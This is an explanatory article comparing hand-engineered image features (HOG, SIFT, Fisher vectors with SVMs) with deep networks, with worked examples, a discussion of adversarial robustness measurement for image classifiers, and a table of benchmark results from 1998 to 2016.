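# Hand-engineered features, deep learning and the sensitivity of image classifiers to small perturbations

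## What an image classifier does and how a small change is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Until about 2012, most classifiers ran a simple learning algorithm on measurements that experts had designed, such as counts of the edge directions in each part of the picture. Deep networks, which learn their own measurements from the raw picture, have since replaced them on almost every benchmark. Someone with access to such a network can usually change the label it returns by altering the picture so slightly that people do not notice. What did the field gain by having networks learn these measurements instead of having experts design them? And does the sensitivity to tiny changes come from deep learning, or do other image classifiers share it?

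### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three whole numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. A 224 by 224 picture, a common input size for deep networks, is therefore a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A 32 by 32 picture from CIFAR-10, a small ten-class dataset used in much robustness research, is a list of 3,072. Each list is a vector, a point in a space with one axis per number, which makes it possible to measure the distance between two images.

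A classifier is a function from that list to one score per class, and it labels the image with the highest-scoring class. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), a set of Stanford lecture slides, gives an example with three classes and a picture of four grey pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. In its linear classifier, each class has one weight per pixel, and the class's score is the weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. For "dog" the weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the constant is 3.2, so the score is 84 + 300.3 + 50.4 + 0 + 3.2 = 437.9. "Cat" scores −96.8 and "ship" scores 60.75 (the slide has 61.95, which is the sum before the constant of −1.2), so the label is "dog". A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 needs 30,720 weights and ten constants. A deep network also takes in pixels and outputs class scores, but it chains many layers of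 weighted sums, with simple non-linear steps between them.

The weights and constants, together called the parameters, are learned from labelled examples rather than set by hand. Training needs a single number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the current parameters are. The usual loss turns the scores into probabilities, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, and then takes the negative natural log of the correct class's probability. In the slides, scores of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. If the first class is correct, the loss is −ln 0.13, or 2.04. Full confidence in the right answer would give a loss of 0, and a ten-class classifier with equal scores for every class has a loss of ln 10, about 2.3. Training then computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes slightly. It shifts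 all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the training images.

The same calculation can extend back to the picture, with the parameters held fixed. The gradient then has one entry per pixel value, which is how much the loss would change if that value went up slightly. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Image Classification with CNNs* that this gradient always has the same shape as the input, so for a 224 by 224 photograph it is another list of 150,528 numbers. According to course slides from the University of Illinois, training modifies the weights to reduce the error, whereas an adversarial example modifies the image to increase it.

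In the four-pixel case, the gradient of the dog score is the row of dog weights. Its first three entries are positive, so lowering each of the first three pixels by 8 reduces the dog score by 8 × (1.5 + 1.3 + 2.1) = 39.2. If the second pixel is raised by 8 instead, the change is the same size, but the score falls by only 18.4 because the second pixel's effect partly cancels the other two. "Dog" still has the highest score by a wide margin in both cases.

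### Training images, test images and scores

Good results on the training examples are weak evidence that a classifier will work on new images. The nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores every training image and gives a new image the label of the closest stored one. It is always right on its training images, since each is its own nearest neighbour, but it may do very badly on others. Researchers therefore set aside a test set, and usually also a validation set for choosing settings such as how many neighbours to use. Li and colleagues tell their students to run on the test set only once, at the end.

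The most important benchmark here is the 1,000-class part of ImageNet used for a yearly contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers gathered photographs from Flickr and image search engines and paid people online to check them. From 2012 the set had 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers withheld. Each photograph has one label, even if it shows several things, and the classes include 120 breeds of dog. A single guess is a harsh test under those conditions, so the contest let each program submit a list of guesses and scored the best of them. The two usual scores come from this practice. Top-1 accuracy counts an answer as right if the true label is the first guess, and top-5 accuracy if it is among the first five.

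### Who designs the features, and how deep the learning goes

A feature is a quantity that a classifier computes from an image and uses to calculate its scores. For example, a colour histogram counts the pixels in each range of colour, regardless of their position. It is a hand-engineered feature because a person wrote its formula and training does not change it. Maji (2025), in lecture slides from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, divides the traditional recognition system into two stages. The first extracts hand-designed features, and the second is a trainable classifier, often a generic one such as a support vector machine. A support vector machine places the boundary between two classes as far as it can from the nearest examples of either. Training adjusts only the second stage of this system, whereas in a network with end-to-end learning it adjusts every stage from pixels to label.

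It is tempting to treat this as one switch with an old setting and a new one. There are really two choices in it, who designs the features and how many layers of learned computation there are, and they can vary separately:

| What the learned part receives | Shallow learned part | Deep learned part |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Linear model or nearest neighbours on pixels | Network trained end to end |
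| Hand-engineered features | Support vector machine on edge counts | Deep network on edge counts |

The term "classical classifier" covers the whole shallow column, with or without designed features. The linear model on raw pixels fits the term awkwardly because no expert designed anything for it and, as Li and colleagues put it, it can learn only one whole-image template per class. Experimenters can also build other mixtures, for example by freezing the features that a deep network has learned and training a new linear model on them.

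If an attack experiment finds that a deep network is easier to fool than a linear model on raw pixels, the result may reflect depth or the kind of features that depth makes possible. It cannot be evidence about hand-engineered features, because neither system has any.

### Measuring the size of a change

Call the original image *x* and the list of changes to its values δ, so that the altered image is *x* + δ. Robustness researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, which makes one grey level equal to 1/255. A norm boils δ down to a single size, and two norms dominate. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two images, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm that an attacker may use. (A less common choice, the L0 norm, counts how many values change at all; Akhtar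 and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, describe attacks under all three.)

An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value in an image move up or down independently by up to 8 grey levels out of 255. Small changes add up over many values, so if all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 photograph move by 4/255, the L2 distance is (4/255) × √150,528, or about 6.1. An L2 budget lets the attacker change some values much more than others. With a budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 picture, one value can change by 127 grey levels while the others stay the same, or all 3,072 can change by a little over 2 levels each.

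*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, sets the budgets that most later work uses: 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. These budgets come from earlier papers, which chose them so that the true label should stay the same. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the usual L∞ budget is much larger, at 0.3 according to *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019). A change of that size is 76 grey levels, which is easy to see, though the digit generally stays readable. A robustness figure therefore means little unless it is reported with its dataset, norm and budget.

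These norms are a poor substitute for human eyesight. Researchers would like to require that the altered image be "visually indistinguishable" from a natural one, but *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) notes that human perception is hard to define rigorously and uses an L∞ bound instead. Li and colleagues give three altered copies of a portrait, one with parts covered, one shifted sideways by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are the same pixel distance from the original, but most viewers would notice the covered parts and miss the shift.

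Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that norm budgets are a "highly limited" model of real threats, but defend them because a precise budget makes claims testable and because a classifier that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. A classifier that withstands these small changes may still fail under realistic attacks. Even with this limitation, norm budgets seem reasonable for comparing classifiers.

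### Crafted, random and natural changes

Carlini and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input "specifically designed" to make a machine learning system err. In image research, the term refers more narrowly to a misclassified image within ε of a natural one. Papers often also require that the classifier labelled the original correctly, but some count any change of label. The attacker may seek any error or a particular wrong class. Robustness tests normally assume that the attacker knows the full model, including its parameters, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

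An adversarial example differs from noise because it is designed. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting even one failure, so the system looks flawless to a tester. An attacker searches for the failure instead of sampling at random. A classifier can therefore do well when tested on random inputs (the average case) and terribly when tested by an attacker (the worst case).

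Natural variation between images is usually large. When the camera moves, every pixel changes. The light may also shift, a cat may curl up, or a sofa may hide half of it. Such changes can put two pictures of the same cat far apart in any norm, but a useful classifier has to give them the same label. Researchers also test on common corruptions such as blur and sensor noise, which fall between natural variation and adversarial perturbations. These changes are visible, and no attacker chooses them. Croce and colleagues keep a separate leaderboard for corruptions, where the score is an average over types and severities.

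### Clean and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which it correctly labels both the unaltered image and every altered version within the budget, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports an ordinary deep network with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255.

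There are too many altered versions of an image to check every one. Even if each value may move only by whole grey levels, a budget of 8/255 leaves up to 17 options for each of the 3,072 values. That allows up to 17^3,072 versions, a number with almost 3,800 digits. A general shortcut is unlikely. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which puts it among problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

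So researchers run attacks, which are search procedures for a harmful δ. If an attack finds one, the classifier is not robust on that image, but if it fails, a better attack might still find one. The share of images still classified correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and stronger attacks lower that bound.

A classifier's measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has become the standard test. One CIFAR-10 network it tested had a clean accuracy of 85.34% and a robust accuracy, as reported by its creators, of 58%. Run separately, the four attacks gave robust accuracies of 57.00%, 53.43%, 53.83% and 61.37%. Counting an image as misclassified if any of the four succeeded gave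 53.42%. The network and the perturbation budget were the same throughout, so a tester using only the weakest attack would have published a figure about eight points higher than the combined result. Seven of the eight most robust CIFAR-10 networks in the comparison scored between 0.27 and 4.58 points below their published figures.

Certification, by contrast, proves that no change within the budget can make the classifier get a given image wrong. This gives a lower bound on robustness, often well below the true value. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) presents both measuring robustness with a fixed budget and an alternative, which is to look for the smallest change that causes an error. Here too, an attack may fail to find the smallest such change.

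The choice of attack strongly affects any comparison between deep networks and classical classifiers, because the standard attacks follow the gradient and some classifiers barely have one. The output of a decision tree, for instance, changes in jumps and is flat in between, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow. Croce and colleagues exclude zero-gradient models from their leaderboard because such models can defeat the usual attacks without being any more robust. A classical classifier that survives an attack built for deep networks therefore still has to be tested with an attack built for its own type of model.

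## How hand-engineered pipelines and deep networks compute a label

Suppose a grey photograph contains this 4 by 4 patch, where the top left corner of a bright object meets a dark background:

```
20   20    40    40
20   20   100   100
20   20   100   100
20   20   100    80
```

A hand-engineered pipeline and a deep network both start with arithmetic on small neighbourhoods of pixels like this one, and much of the arithmetic is the same. They differ mainly in where the numbers used in the arithmetic come from and how many times they repeat it.

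### One HOG cell by hand

The histogram of oriented gradients, or HOG, records which way the edges run in each part of an image. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced it in 2005 for finding pedestrians. For each pixel, it subtracts the left neighbour from the right one to get a horizontal gradient, and the neighbour above from the one below to get a vertical gradient. In the patch, only the four inner pixels have all their neighbours, so let those four be the cell. (Dalal and Triggs mostly used cells of 8 by 8 pixels.)

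The upper-right pixel of the four has 100 to its right, 20 to its left, 100 below and 40 above. Its gradient is therefore (80, 60), with length √(80² + 60²) = 100 and direction arctan(60/80), about 37°. The other three have the gradient (80, 0), with length 80 and direction 0°.

Each pixel adds the length of its gradient to the bin for its direction. With nine bins of 20° each, the 0–20° bin gets 80 + 80 + 80 = 240, the 20–40° bin gets 100, and the other seven get nothing. The full method splits each pixel's contribution between the two nearest bins, so the totals change gradually as the edge turns.

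The last step is normalisation. HOG joins the histograms of neighbouring cells into a block, usually two cells by two, and divides every entry by the block's Euclidean length. If this cell formed a block by itself, the length would be √(240² + 100²) = 260, and the two non-zero entries would become 0.92 and 0.38.

These steps make the result insensitive to particular changes. Adding 30 to every pixel leaves all the differences unchanged, so overall brightness has no effect. Halving every pixel halves the histogram to 120 and 50, but it also halves the length to 130, so contrast has no effect either. An edge can also move a little inside the cell without changing the histogram much, because the cell only counts votes.

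A classifier running on HOG cannot use brightness, contrast or exact position, even where they would help. The nine orientation bins cover only 180°, so HOG also discards which side of an edge is brighter. Dalal and Triggs found that this worked well for pedestrians, whose clothes may be lighter or darker than the street behind them. Their 64 by 128 pixel detection window, divided into overlapping blocks, gives 3,780 numbers.

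### SIFT: describing a region wherever it appears

The scale-invariant feature transform, or SIFT, also counts edge directions, but it describes one small region at a time and accounts more carefully for the region's size and orientation. Lowe (1999) developed it in *Object Recognition from Local Scale-Invariant Features* to find particular objects in cluttered scenes, describing each region with 160 numbers. The version that became standard, from Lowe's (2004) *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, uses 128.

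The program first chooses which regions to describe. It blurs the image by increasing amounts, subtracts each blurred copy from the next, and looks for points that are higher or lower than all 26 of their neighbours: eight in the same difference image and nine in each of those for the scales above and below. A 500 by 500 pixel image yields about 2,000 such points. A blob stands out most at a blur that matches its size, so the program uses that blur to set the size of the region. A photograph taken from closer up should therefore produce the same region, only larger. To account for rotation, the program makes a histogram of the gradient directions around the point and measures all later directions relative to the highest peak.

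To build the description, the program samples gradients on a 16 by 16 grid, divides the grid into 4 by 4 subregions, and makes an eight-direction histogram for each, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. A gradient can shift by up to four samples and still count in the same histogram, so small distortions from a change of viewpoint have little effect on the description. The program then scales the list to length 1, caps every entry at 0.2, and rescales. The cap limits the effect of light from a new angle, which can make some gradients much stronger without changing their directions much.

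Lowe took the idea of tolerating shifts from complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to an edge at a particular orientation even if it moves a little. In simulations by Edelman, Intrator and Poggio that he cites, this tolerance raised recognition of objects turned by 20° from 35% to 94%. Lowe designed the formula by hand but chose its constants by experiment. He chose the value 0.2 by testing on photographs of the same objects in different light, and the grid size by matching surfaces tilted by 50°, where larger descriptors did worse.

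Lowe also tested SIFT by adding random noise of up to 10% of the brightness range to every pixel, and it still assigned the right orientation about 95% of the time. This is good evidence of robustness in the average case, but Lowe did not choose the noise to cause errors.

SIFT was originally designed for matching points between images. In a review of local features written after deep learning had reached the field, Csurka, Humenberger and Dance reported that SIFT still performed as well as or better than recent learned features in 3D reconstruction and localisation. Image classifiers usually compute SIFT on a regular grid instead of searching for distinctive points. Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues (2014), in *Return of the Devil in the Details*, for example, placed a descriptor every three pixels at seven scales. Most such systems also omit the step that corrects for rotation, since a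 descriptor that ignores rotation cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9, and most photographs are already upright.

### From thousands of descriptors to one vector

At this stage, a photograph has thousands of descriptors. Their number varies from image to image, but a classifier needs a list of fixed length. In *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints* (2004), Csurka, Dance and colleagues borrowed a solution from text classification, where a program can often guess a document's topic by counting its words and ignoring their order. Images have no words, so the researchers had to create a visual equivalent.

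Csurka and colleagues had 1,776 photographs of seven kinds of thing, including faces, bikes and books, with about 640,000 descriptors in all. They grouped a sample of these descriptors into *k* clusters using an algorithm called *k*-means, which places *k* centres, assigns each descriptor to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its descriptors, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The centres are the "visual words". A new image is then represented by *k* counts, which are the numbers of its descriptors closest to each word. They settled on 1,000 words because 2,500 gave only slightly fewer errors. They note that a word need not correspond to anything recognisable, such as an eye or a wheel.

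The counts do not depend on where the object is, and hiding part of the object removes only some of them. But Zhang (2007) points out that such methods throw away all information about spatial layout. A face with its mouth above its eyes would have nearly the same counts as an ordinary one. A common fix, the spatial pyramid, makes separate lists of counts for parts of the image. Chatfield and colleagues used eight regions: the whole picture, three strips and four quarters.

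The rounding also loses information, because two rather different descriptors count as the same word if they share a nearest centre. In 2007, Perronnin and Dance, in *Fisher Kernels on Visual Vocabularies for Image Categorization*, proposed recording how the descriptors differ from the words as well as how many there are. The result is the Fisher vector. It replaces the cluster centres with *K* bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, which together model the descriptors found in typical images. Gaussian *k* has a mean μₖ, a spread σₖ and a weight wₖ, which is its share of all descriptors. Suppose an image has *T* descriptors x₁, …, x_T, and let γₜ(k) be the probability that xₜ belongs to Gaussian *k*. Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, give the two parts of the vector for each Gaussian as:

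uₖ = 1/(T√wₖ) × Σₜ γₜ(k) (xₜ − μₖ)/σₖ

vₖ = 1/(T√(2wₖ)) × Σₜ γₜ(k) [(xₜ − μₖ)²/σₖ² − 1]

The first, u, measures whether the image's descriptors lie to one side of the typical value, and the second, v, measures whether they are more or less spread out than usual. For example, if each descriptor is a single number and there is one Gaussian with mean 5, spread 2 and weight 1, an image with descriptors 3 and 7 has u = 0 and v = 0, so it looks typical. An image with descriptors 1 and 9 also has u = 0, but its v is (3 + 3)/(2√2), or about 2.1. A bag of visual words would give both images the same count of two.

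These formulas are the rescaled gradient of the log-probability of the image's descriptors with respect to the model's means and spreads. They give the direction in which the model would have to change to fit this image better. Fitting ordinary background requires hardly any change to the model, so most of the background drops out.

Each Gaussian has *D* means and *D* spreads, where *D* is the length of a descriptor, so *K* Gaussians give a vector of 2*KD* numbers. Chatfield and colleagues compressed SIFT from 128 numbers to 80 and used 256 Gaussians, for 2 × 256 × 80 = 40,960 numbers. Using eight regions raises the total to 327,680. Adding the word counts back would make the length (2*D* + 1)*K*, but Sánchez and colleagues found no gain from this.

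Two more steps mattered a lot. One replaces each entry by its square root, keeping the sign, so that a patch repeated hundreds of times, as in a brick wall, does not outweigh the rest. The other scales the vector to length 1. Sánchez and colleagues gave two explanations for why scaling helps. One was that it cancels differences in how much background images contain. They tested this by cropping the pictures to a single object, which leaves little background. Scaling still helped considerably, which they took as evidence against that explanation. People often kept steps in hand-engineered pipelines because they worked, and explained them only later, if at all.

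### The support vector machine

The final stage is usually a linear support vector machine. For two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, it computes the score w·x + b, where x is the feature vector, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. It assigns the image to the class y = +1 if the score is positive.

Training seeks the widest possible margin between the boundary and the nearest examples. If those examples score exactly +1 and −1, the margin is 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so a wide margin means small weights. Real classes overlap, so training allows some violations at a price *C* and minimises

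½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

An example adds nothing to the sum if it is on the correct side of the boundary and its score has an absolute value of at least 1. Suppose the two features are the HOG entries from earlier, 0.92 and 0.38, with weights 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. The score is about 0.96. If the true label is +1, the example is classified correctly but still adds 0.04 because it lies slightly inside the margin. Its distance from the boundary is 0.96/√5, or about 0.43.

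The margin is a distance in feature space. How much the pixels must change to alter the label also depends on how quickly the features change with the pixels, so a wide margin does not guarantee robustness to small changes in the image.

With more than two classes, the usual method is to train one support vector machine per class to separate it from all the others, then pick the class with the highest score. Csurka and colleagues did this with seven classes. A support vector machine can also draw curved boundaries by comparing examples through a function called a kernel, but according to Sánchez and colleagues, the computation needed to train such a machine grows somewhere between the square and the cube of the number of images. That is impractical for a million images. The Fisher vector was attractive partly because it gave good results with a linear machine, for which the computation grows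 only in proportion to the number of images.

### One convolution on the same patch

A convolutional network starts with the same pixels. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Take this 3 by 3 filter:

```
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
```

The filter fits in the 4 by 4 patch at four positions. At the top left, its right column covers 40, 100 and 100 and its left column covers three 20s, so the sum is 240 − 60 = 180. The sum is 180 at the top right, 240 at the bottom left and 220 at the bottom right. The filter responds most strongly where a vertical edge spans its full height and is bright on the right.

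Next, the network adds a learned constant, say −200, which gives −20, −20, 40 and 20. It then applies a non-linear function to each result. For many years the usual choice was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so gives 0, 0, 40 and 20. Without a non-linear function, adding layers would not help, because any stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer, just as doubling a number and then tripling it is the same as multiplying it by six.

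Finally, pooling summarises each small neighbourhood by one number. Max pooling over the four positions keeps the largest value, 40, which indicates a strong vertical edge somewhere in the patch.

Convolution uses the same weights everywhere, so if an object moves, the responses move with it. Pooling then discards their exact position, much as a HOG cell does. The ReLU discards how far below the threshold a weak response was. None of these steps deals with lighting or rotation. Early networks often included a normalisation layer that reduces the effect of contrast, but otherwise a network has to learn from examples to tolerate such changes. Chatfield and colleagues randomly cropped, mirrored and recoloured their training images to help with this.

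Convolutional networks resemble HOG in more than pooling. A filter with −1 and 1 on either side of the centre and zeros elsewhere gives exactly the horizontal gradients in the worked cell, 80 at every position. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) rebuilt all of HOG and SIFT as small convolutional networks. One set of filters measures the gradient along several directions (8 for SIFT, 18 for their version of HOG), a non-linear step sorts it into bins, further filters add up the bins over cells, and a final layer normalises the result. The output was numerically indistinguishable from that of standard software. However, the sorting step needed a special function rather than a standard network component, and the filters were far simpler than the ones that networks learn.

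They did this to calculate how HOG and SIFT change when the pixels change. Hand-engineered features can evidently also have a usable gradient, which an attacker could follow as readily as in a deep network. However, assigning each descriptor to its nearest visual word blocks the gradient, because the assignment stays the same until it suddenly jumps. The Fisher vector avoids this problem because its probabilities vary smoothly.

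Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted the features by searching for images whose features matched a given list. They found HOG, SIFT and the early layers of deep networks to be largely invertible, so these stages keep most of the information in the image. Deep networks become more tolerant to changes layer by layer. In the classical pipeline, most of the information loss probably happens when the descriptors are pooled into one vector.

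### Stacking layers and training them together

The next layer of a network runs filters over the outputs of the first, and each filter learns to detect a useful combination of edges. Later layers combine the outputs of the layer before them in the same way, so each unit depends on a larger area of the image. In AlexNet, the 2012 network that won the ImageNet contest, a first-layer unit depends on a square 11 pixels wide. Mahendran and Vedaldi list the widths for the next four convolutional layers as 51, 99, 131 and 163 pixels. A hand-engineered pipeline instead goes straight from small regions to a summary of the whole image.

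Backpropagation computes how the loss changes with each filter weight by applying the chain rule of calculus from the last layer to the first. Suppose the calculation through the later layers gives a derivative of −0.5 for the pooled value of 40, meaning that a small increase in this value lowers the loss by half as much. Max pooling passes this derivative back only to the position that supplied the 40, at the bottom left. The ReLU passes it on unchanged because its input there was positive. Each weight's derivative is then −0.5 times the pixel it multiplied. The three pixels in every row under the filter were 20, 20 and 100, so the derivatives for each row of weights are −10, −10 and −50.

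If the training step is 0.001 times the derivative, the left weights go from −1 to −0.99, the middle ones from 0 to 0.01 and the right ones from 1 to 1.05. On the same patch, the weighted sum at the bottom left is now 3 × (−19.8 + 0.2 + 105) = 256.2, and the pooled value is 56.2 instead of 40 (ignoring a tiny change in the constant). The filter now responds more strongly to this kind of edge because a larger response helps the layers above compute the correct label.

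This procedure is efficient enough to make large networks possible. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all the weights and takes only a few times as much computation as computing the label, whereas testing each of 60 million weights separately would take 60 million runs. Multiplying by the filter's weights instead of the pixels gives the gradient with respect to the image, which an attacker uses.

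### From the neocognitron to AlexNet

Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron had most of this structure in 1980. It alternated layers of "S-cells", which detected a pattern at a particular place, with layers of "C-cells", which responded if the pattern appeared anywhere nearby. Like SIFT, it imitated the simple and complex cells of the visual cortex. Its S-cells used the same weights at every position, which is the essential idea of convolution. But it learned one layer at a time and without labels, so its training did not select for features that distinguish the classes.

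Backpropagation supplied the missing training signal. The calculation dates from around 1970, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known as a way to train neural networks in 1986. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs used it to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postal codes. The network took 16 by 16 pixel images and had 9,760 parameters, and training on about 7,300 digits took three days on a workstation. LeCun's team chose the filter sizes and the connections between layers but designed no features by hand. By 1998 the design had grown into LeNet-5, which took 32 by 32 pixel images and had about 60,000 parameters.

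AlexNet kept the same general plan but was about a thousand times larger. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017; the journal version of their 2012 paper) describes a network with 60 million parameters and 650,000 neurons. It has five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. Since 1998, ImageNet had supplied 1.2 million labelled photographs, and graphics processors had become fast enough to train a network on them. ReLUs made training faster than the S-shaped functions used in earlier networks. AlexNet's error rate was far below that of the Fisher vector systems.

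Chatfield and colleagues trained CNN-F, a network closely related to AlexNet. Its layer sizes show how much convolution reduces the number of weights. The first layer has 64 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for a total of 23,232 weights. If every position had its own copy of each filter, the layer would need about 68 million weights. If every output were also connected to the whole image instead of one small square, it would need 28 billion. The five convolutional layers together have 2.2 million weights, and the fully connected layers have 58.6 million.

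### Residual networks, transformers and captions

Adding layers should allow a network to compute more complex features, but for a while it did not help. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that an ordinary 56-layer network did worse than a 20-layer one, even on the training images. In principle, the deeper network could have matched the shallower one exactly by having its extra layers pass their input along unchanged, but training did not find that solution.

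Kaiming He and colleagues designed residual networks so that layers pass their input along by default. A group of layers computes some function F(x) and then adds its input back, so the output is x + F(x). To leave the input unchanged, the layers only have to make F(x) zero. The shortcut also helps backpropagation, since the derivative of x + F(x) is 1 plus the derivative of F, so the signal still passes back when the derivative of F is small. They trained networks with 152 layers on ImageNet this way. Although it is much deeper, the 152-layer network has about as many parameters as AlexNet, mainly because it omits most of the fully connected layers.

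Vision transformers, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced in 2020, adapt a design from language processing and drop most of the convolution. A common version cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, turns each patch's 768 pixel values into a vector with one learned linear step, and adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. Attention layers then mix information between patches. Each layer applies three different learned linear functions to every patch's vector to compute a query, a key and a value. The match between one patch's query and a second patch's key determines how much the second patch's value contributes to the first patch's update. If a patch has match scores of 2, 1 and 0 with three patches, the softmax function from the loss calculation turns them into shares of 67%, 24% and 9%.

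In a vision transformer, a patch in one corner can draw on the opposite corner in the first layer, whereas a convolutional network would need many layers to connect them. The weights the transformer uses to combine patches also depend on the image, while a convolution applies the same weights to every image. But the transformer must learn from data that neighbouring pixels are related. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their transformers were somewhat less accurate than comparable residual networks when trained on ImageNet alone, and more accurate after training on about 300 million images.

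Labelling 300 million images by hand is hardly feasible, and a fixed list of classes limits what a network can be used for. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns instead from 400 million images and the text that accompanied them on the internet. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of 32,768 pairs and adjusts both networks so that each image's vector is closer in direction to that of its own text than to those of the other 32,767 texts, and each text's vector is likewise closest to that of its own image.

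To classify a picture, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the sentence whose vector best matches the image's. The sentence vectors act as the rows of weights in a linear classifier, except that the text network computes them on demand. The user can therefore change the list of classes without any training. CLIP's image network can be a residual network or a vision transformer, so CLIP was new mainly in the source of its labels.

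### What people design and what training sets

An AlexNet-style network and a Fisher vector pipeline both end in a linear classifier, which is the last layer in the network and a support vector machine in the pipeline. Chatfield and colleagues could therefore remove a network's last layer, train support vector machines on the 4,096 outputs of the layer below, and compare them directly with those trained on Fisher vectors. The table compares their two systems, assuming 1,000 classes and no spatial pyramid.

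| | SIFT, Fisher vector and support vector machine | CNN-F, an AlexNet-style network |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed by design | Gradient formula, bins, grid, normalisation, form of the Fisher vector | Number, type and size of layers; training procedure |
| Learned without labels | Compression of SIFT, 256 Gaussians | Nothing |
| Learned from labels | Final linear classifier | All filters and the final linear classifier |
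| Numbers passed to the final classifier | 40,960 | 4,096 |
| Learned parameters | About 41 million | About 61 million |

A classical system can have more parameters than a deep network, although classical models are usually described as small and deep ones as huge. A linear classifier with 40,960 inputs and 1,000 classes has 41 million weights, and with the eight-region pyramid it would have 328 million, over five times as many as the network. The network differs in where its parameters are. Only about 4 million of them are in the final classifier, whereas nearly all of the classical system's are.

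This is also why networks need more data and computing. A few thousand photographs are enough to train a support vector machine on Fisher vectors, because the formula already accounts for lighting and viewpoint. A network starting from random weights has to learn to do this from examples. Chatfield and colleagues took between five days and three weeks to train each of their networks on ImageNet with one graphics processor, depending on the design. For smaller datasets, they reused these networks instead of training new ones. At ImageNet's scale, the bottleneck for classical systems was memory. Sánchez and colleagues calculated that Fisher vectors of about 65,000 numbers each would take up 310 gigabytes for the training set, more than their servers' memory could hold, so they had to compress the vectors.

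People still design parts of deep networks and their training, so describing the change as the end of feature engineering overstates it. Chatfield and colleagues call the structure of a convolutional network "handcrafted". Convolution assumes that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern worth detecting in one place is worth detecting everywhere. People chose these assumptions, which are sensible for photographs. Random cropping and mirroring of the training images are also design choices. Mirroring assumes that a flipped image keeps its label, which holds for cats but would fail for text. Even a vision transformer, which assumes much less, cuts the image into square patches whose size a person picked.

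## Benchmark results from 1998 to 2026

Deep networks replaced hand-engineered pipelines largely because they made fewer errors on public test sets. The table lists the main results. The ImageNet errors are top-5 up to 2017 and top-1 in 2022, so the higher 2022 figure does not mean that performance got worse.

| Year | Benchmark | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | MNIST | Linear classifier on pixels | 12.0% |
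| 1998 | MNIST | Nearest neighbours on pixels | 5.0% |
| 1998 | MNIST | LeNet-5, a convolutional network | 0.95% |
| 2010 | ImageNet, top-5 | SIFT and texture features, support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | ImageNet, top-5 | Fisher vectors, support vector machine | 25.8% |
| 2011 | German traffic signs | Random forest on HOG | 3.86% |
| 2011 | German traffic signs | Committee of convolutional networks | 0.54% |
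| 2012 | ImageNet, top-5 | Fisher vectors, linear classifier | 26.2% |
| 2012 | ImageNet, top-5 | AlexNet | 16.4% (15.3% with extra training data) |
| 2013 | ImageNet, top-5 | Clarifai, convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | ImageNet, top-5 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ImageNet, top-5 | Residual networks | 3.57% |
| 2016 | ImageNet, top-5 | Trimps-Soushen, several networks combined | 2.99% |
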